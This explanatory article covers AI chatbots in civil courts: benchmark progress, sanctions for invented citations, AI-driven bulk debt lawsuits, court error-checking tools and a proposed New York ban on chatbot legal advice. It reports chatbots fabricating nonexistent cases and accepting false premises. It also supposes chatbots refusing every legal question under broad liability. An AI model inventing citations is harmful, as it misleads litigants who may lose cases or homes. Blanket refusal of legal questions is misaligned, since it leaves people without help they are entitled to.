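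The models have improved a great deal. When Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked models from 2023 specific questions about federal cases, even the best got more than half wrong, and the models often accepted false assumptions in the questions. That result is now out of date. Zhang and colleagues report that the top score on LegalBench, a broad test of legal reasoning, rose from about 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026.

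Longer tasks are still difficult. In October the best model met every requirement on 55% of the tasks in a test of legal research, and on 25% in a test of complete legal assignments, up from about 7% in May. A model can score 25% while meeting most requirements, because one that meets each of ten requirements 87% of the time will meet all ten only about a quarter of the time. But one missed requirement, such as a deadline, can lose a case. In these tests the model also gets a clear task and all the documents, which a frightened tenant may not provide.

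### Invented cases

Chatbots still sometimes cite cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of rulings in which courts found that someone had misused AI. Strom counts 52 such rulings in February 2026, up from two in February 2025. By March, US courts had ordered at least 24 self-represented people to pay money over their use of AI, more than half of them since December 2025. The largest penalty, over $66,000, was against a man who kept citing invented cases after apologising for doing so.

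Lawyers do this too, and they have less excuse. In *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026), law professor Harry Surden puts the number of incidents involving lawyers in federal courts at 1,000 or more. Mortgage companies' lawyers complain of invented citations and long-discredited arguments in homeowners' lawsuits, according to *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026).

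Connecticut's judges now require both lawyers and self-represented people to verify everything that AI produces, and threaten to end the cases of those who don't, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The rule is the same for everyone but is harder for some people to follow. A lawyer can check a citation in a minute with a database her firm pays for, while a tenant may not know how to check one. If the court ends the tenant's case, she could lose her home over a false citation in an otherwise good defence. Courts could instead check automatically whether cited cases exist when someone files a document, and give people a few days to fix any false citations. This wouldn't catch real cases that the chatbot has misdescribed.

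### Lawsuits in bulk

Companies were suing people in bulk long before ChatGPT. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau penalised the two largest American debt buyers, partly for filing lawsuits with documents that employees had signed without properly checking. Georgetown Law notes that a handful of companies bring most debt collection lawsuits of this kind and aim to win by default. It accuses Shah and Levy of blaming the poor for a burden on the courts while ignoring corporate filers.

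Cheaper drafting makes it profitable to sue over smaller debts. Suppose a collector spends $150 on each lawsuit and recovers the debt in 30% of them. It makes money only on debts above $500. If AI cuts the cost to $90, it makes money on debts above $300, so it starts suing people who owe $400.

Chatbots could help these people respond. Suppose a collector files 10,000 lawsuits and 7,000 people never answer. If chatbots persuade 1,000 of the 7,000 to answer and half of them win, 500 people are better off. But if AI also lets the collector file 3,000 more lawsuits, another 2,100 people lose by default at the original 70% rate. Nobody has measured either effect in the state courts that hear these cases. In federal court, self-represented defendants have declined, so there is no sign there that chatbots are leading many more defendants to contest their cases.

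Courts can check the plaintiff's papers themselves, which protects people who never answer a lawsuit or don't know to ask a chatbot for help. Stanford researchers are building a tool for the Los Angeles court that looks for legal errors before a judge enters a default judgment. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* says it could catch up to 10% of problematic judgments, a small share but apparently much better than manual review. The same court will also help test AI error checks, referrals to legal help and clearer notices in eviction cases, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026).

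### Should chatbots give legal advice at all?

In March 2026, New York legislators were considering a bill that would ban generative AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue the companies that own them. The argument for the bill is that a lawyer who gives disastrous advice can lose her licence and may have to compensate the client, while a chatbot's user has much less protection. The right to sue might also push AI companies to make their products prompt users for their state of residence or warn them when a case looks weak.

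A complete ban on AI use would take away some people's only source of help. An expert quoted in Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* argues that policymakers should consider what people would have without the imperfect tool. Cohen-Sasson also opposes banning self-represented people from using AI, because courts would find such a ban hard to monitor and would probably enforce it unevenly. He would rather courts train staff, sort cases earlier and test their own AI tools.

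New York could make companies liable for harmful legal advice from their chatbots without adopting the proposed ban on giving any, much as a manufacturer is liable for a defective ladder. If liability were too broad, though, cautious companies might make their chatbots refuse every legal question, which would have the same effect as the ban. This would barely affect debt collectors, because they have lawyers who can use the software for them.
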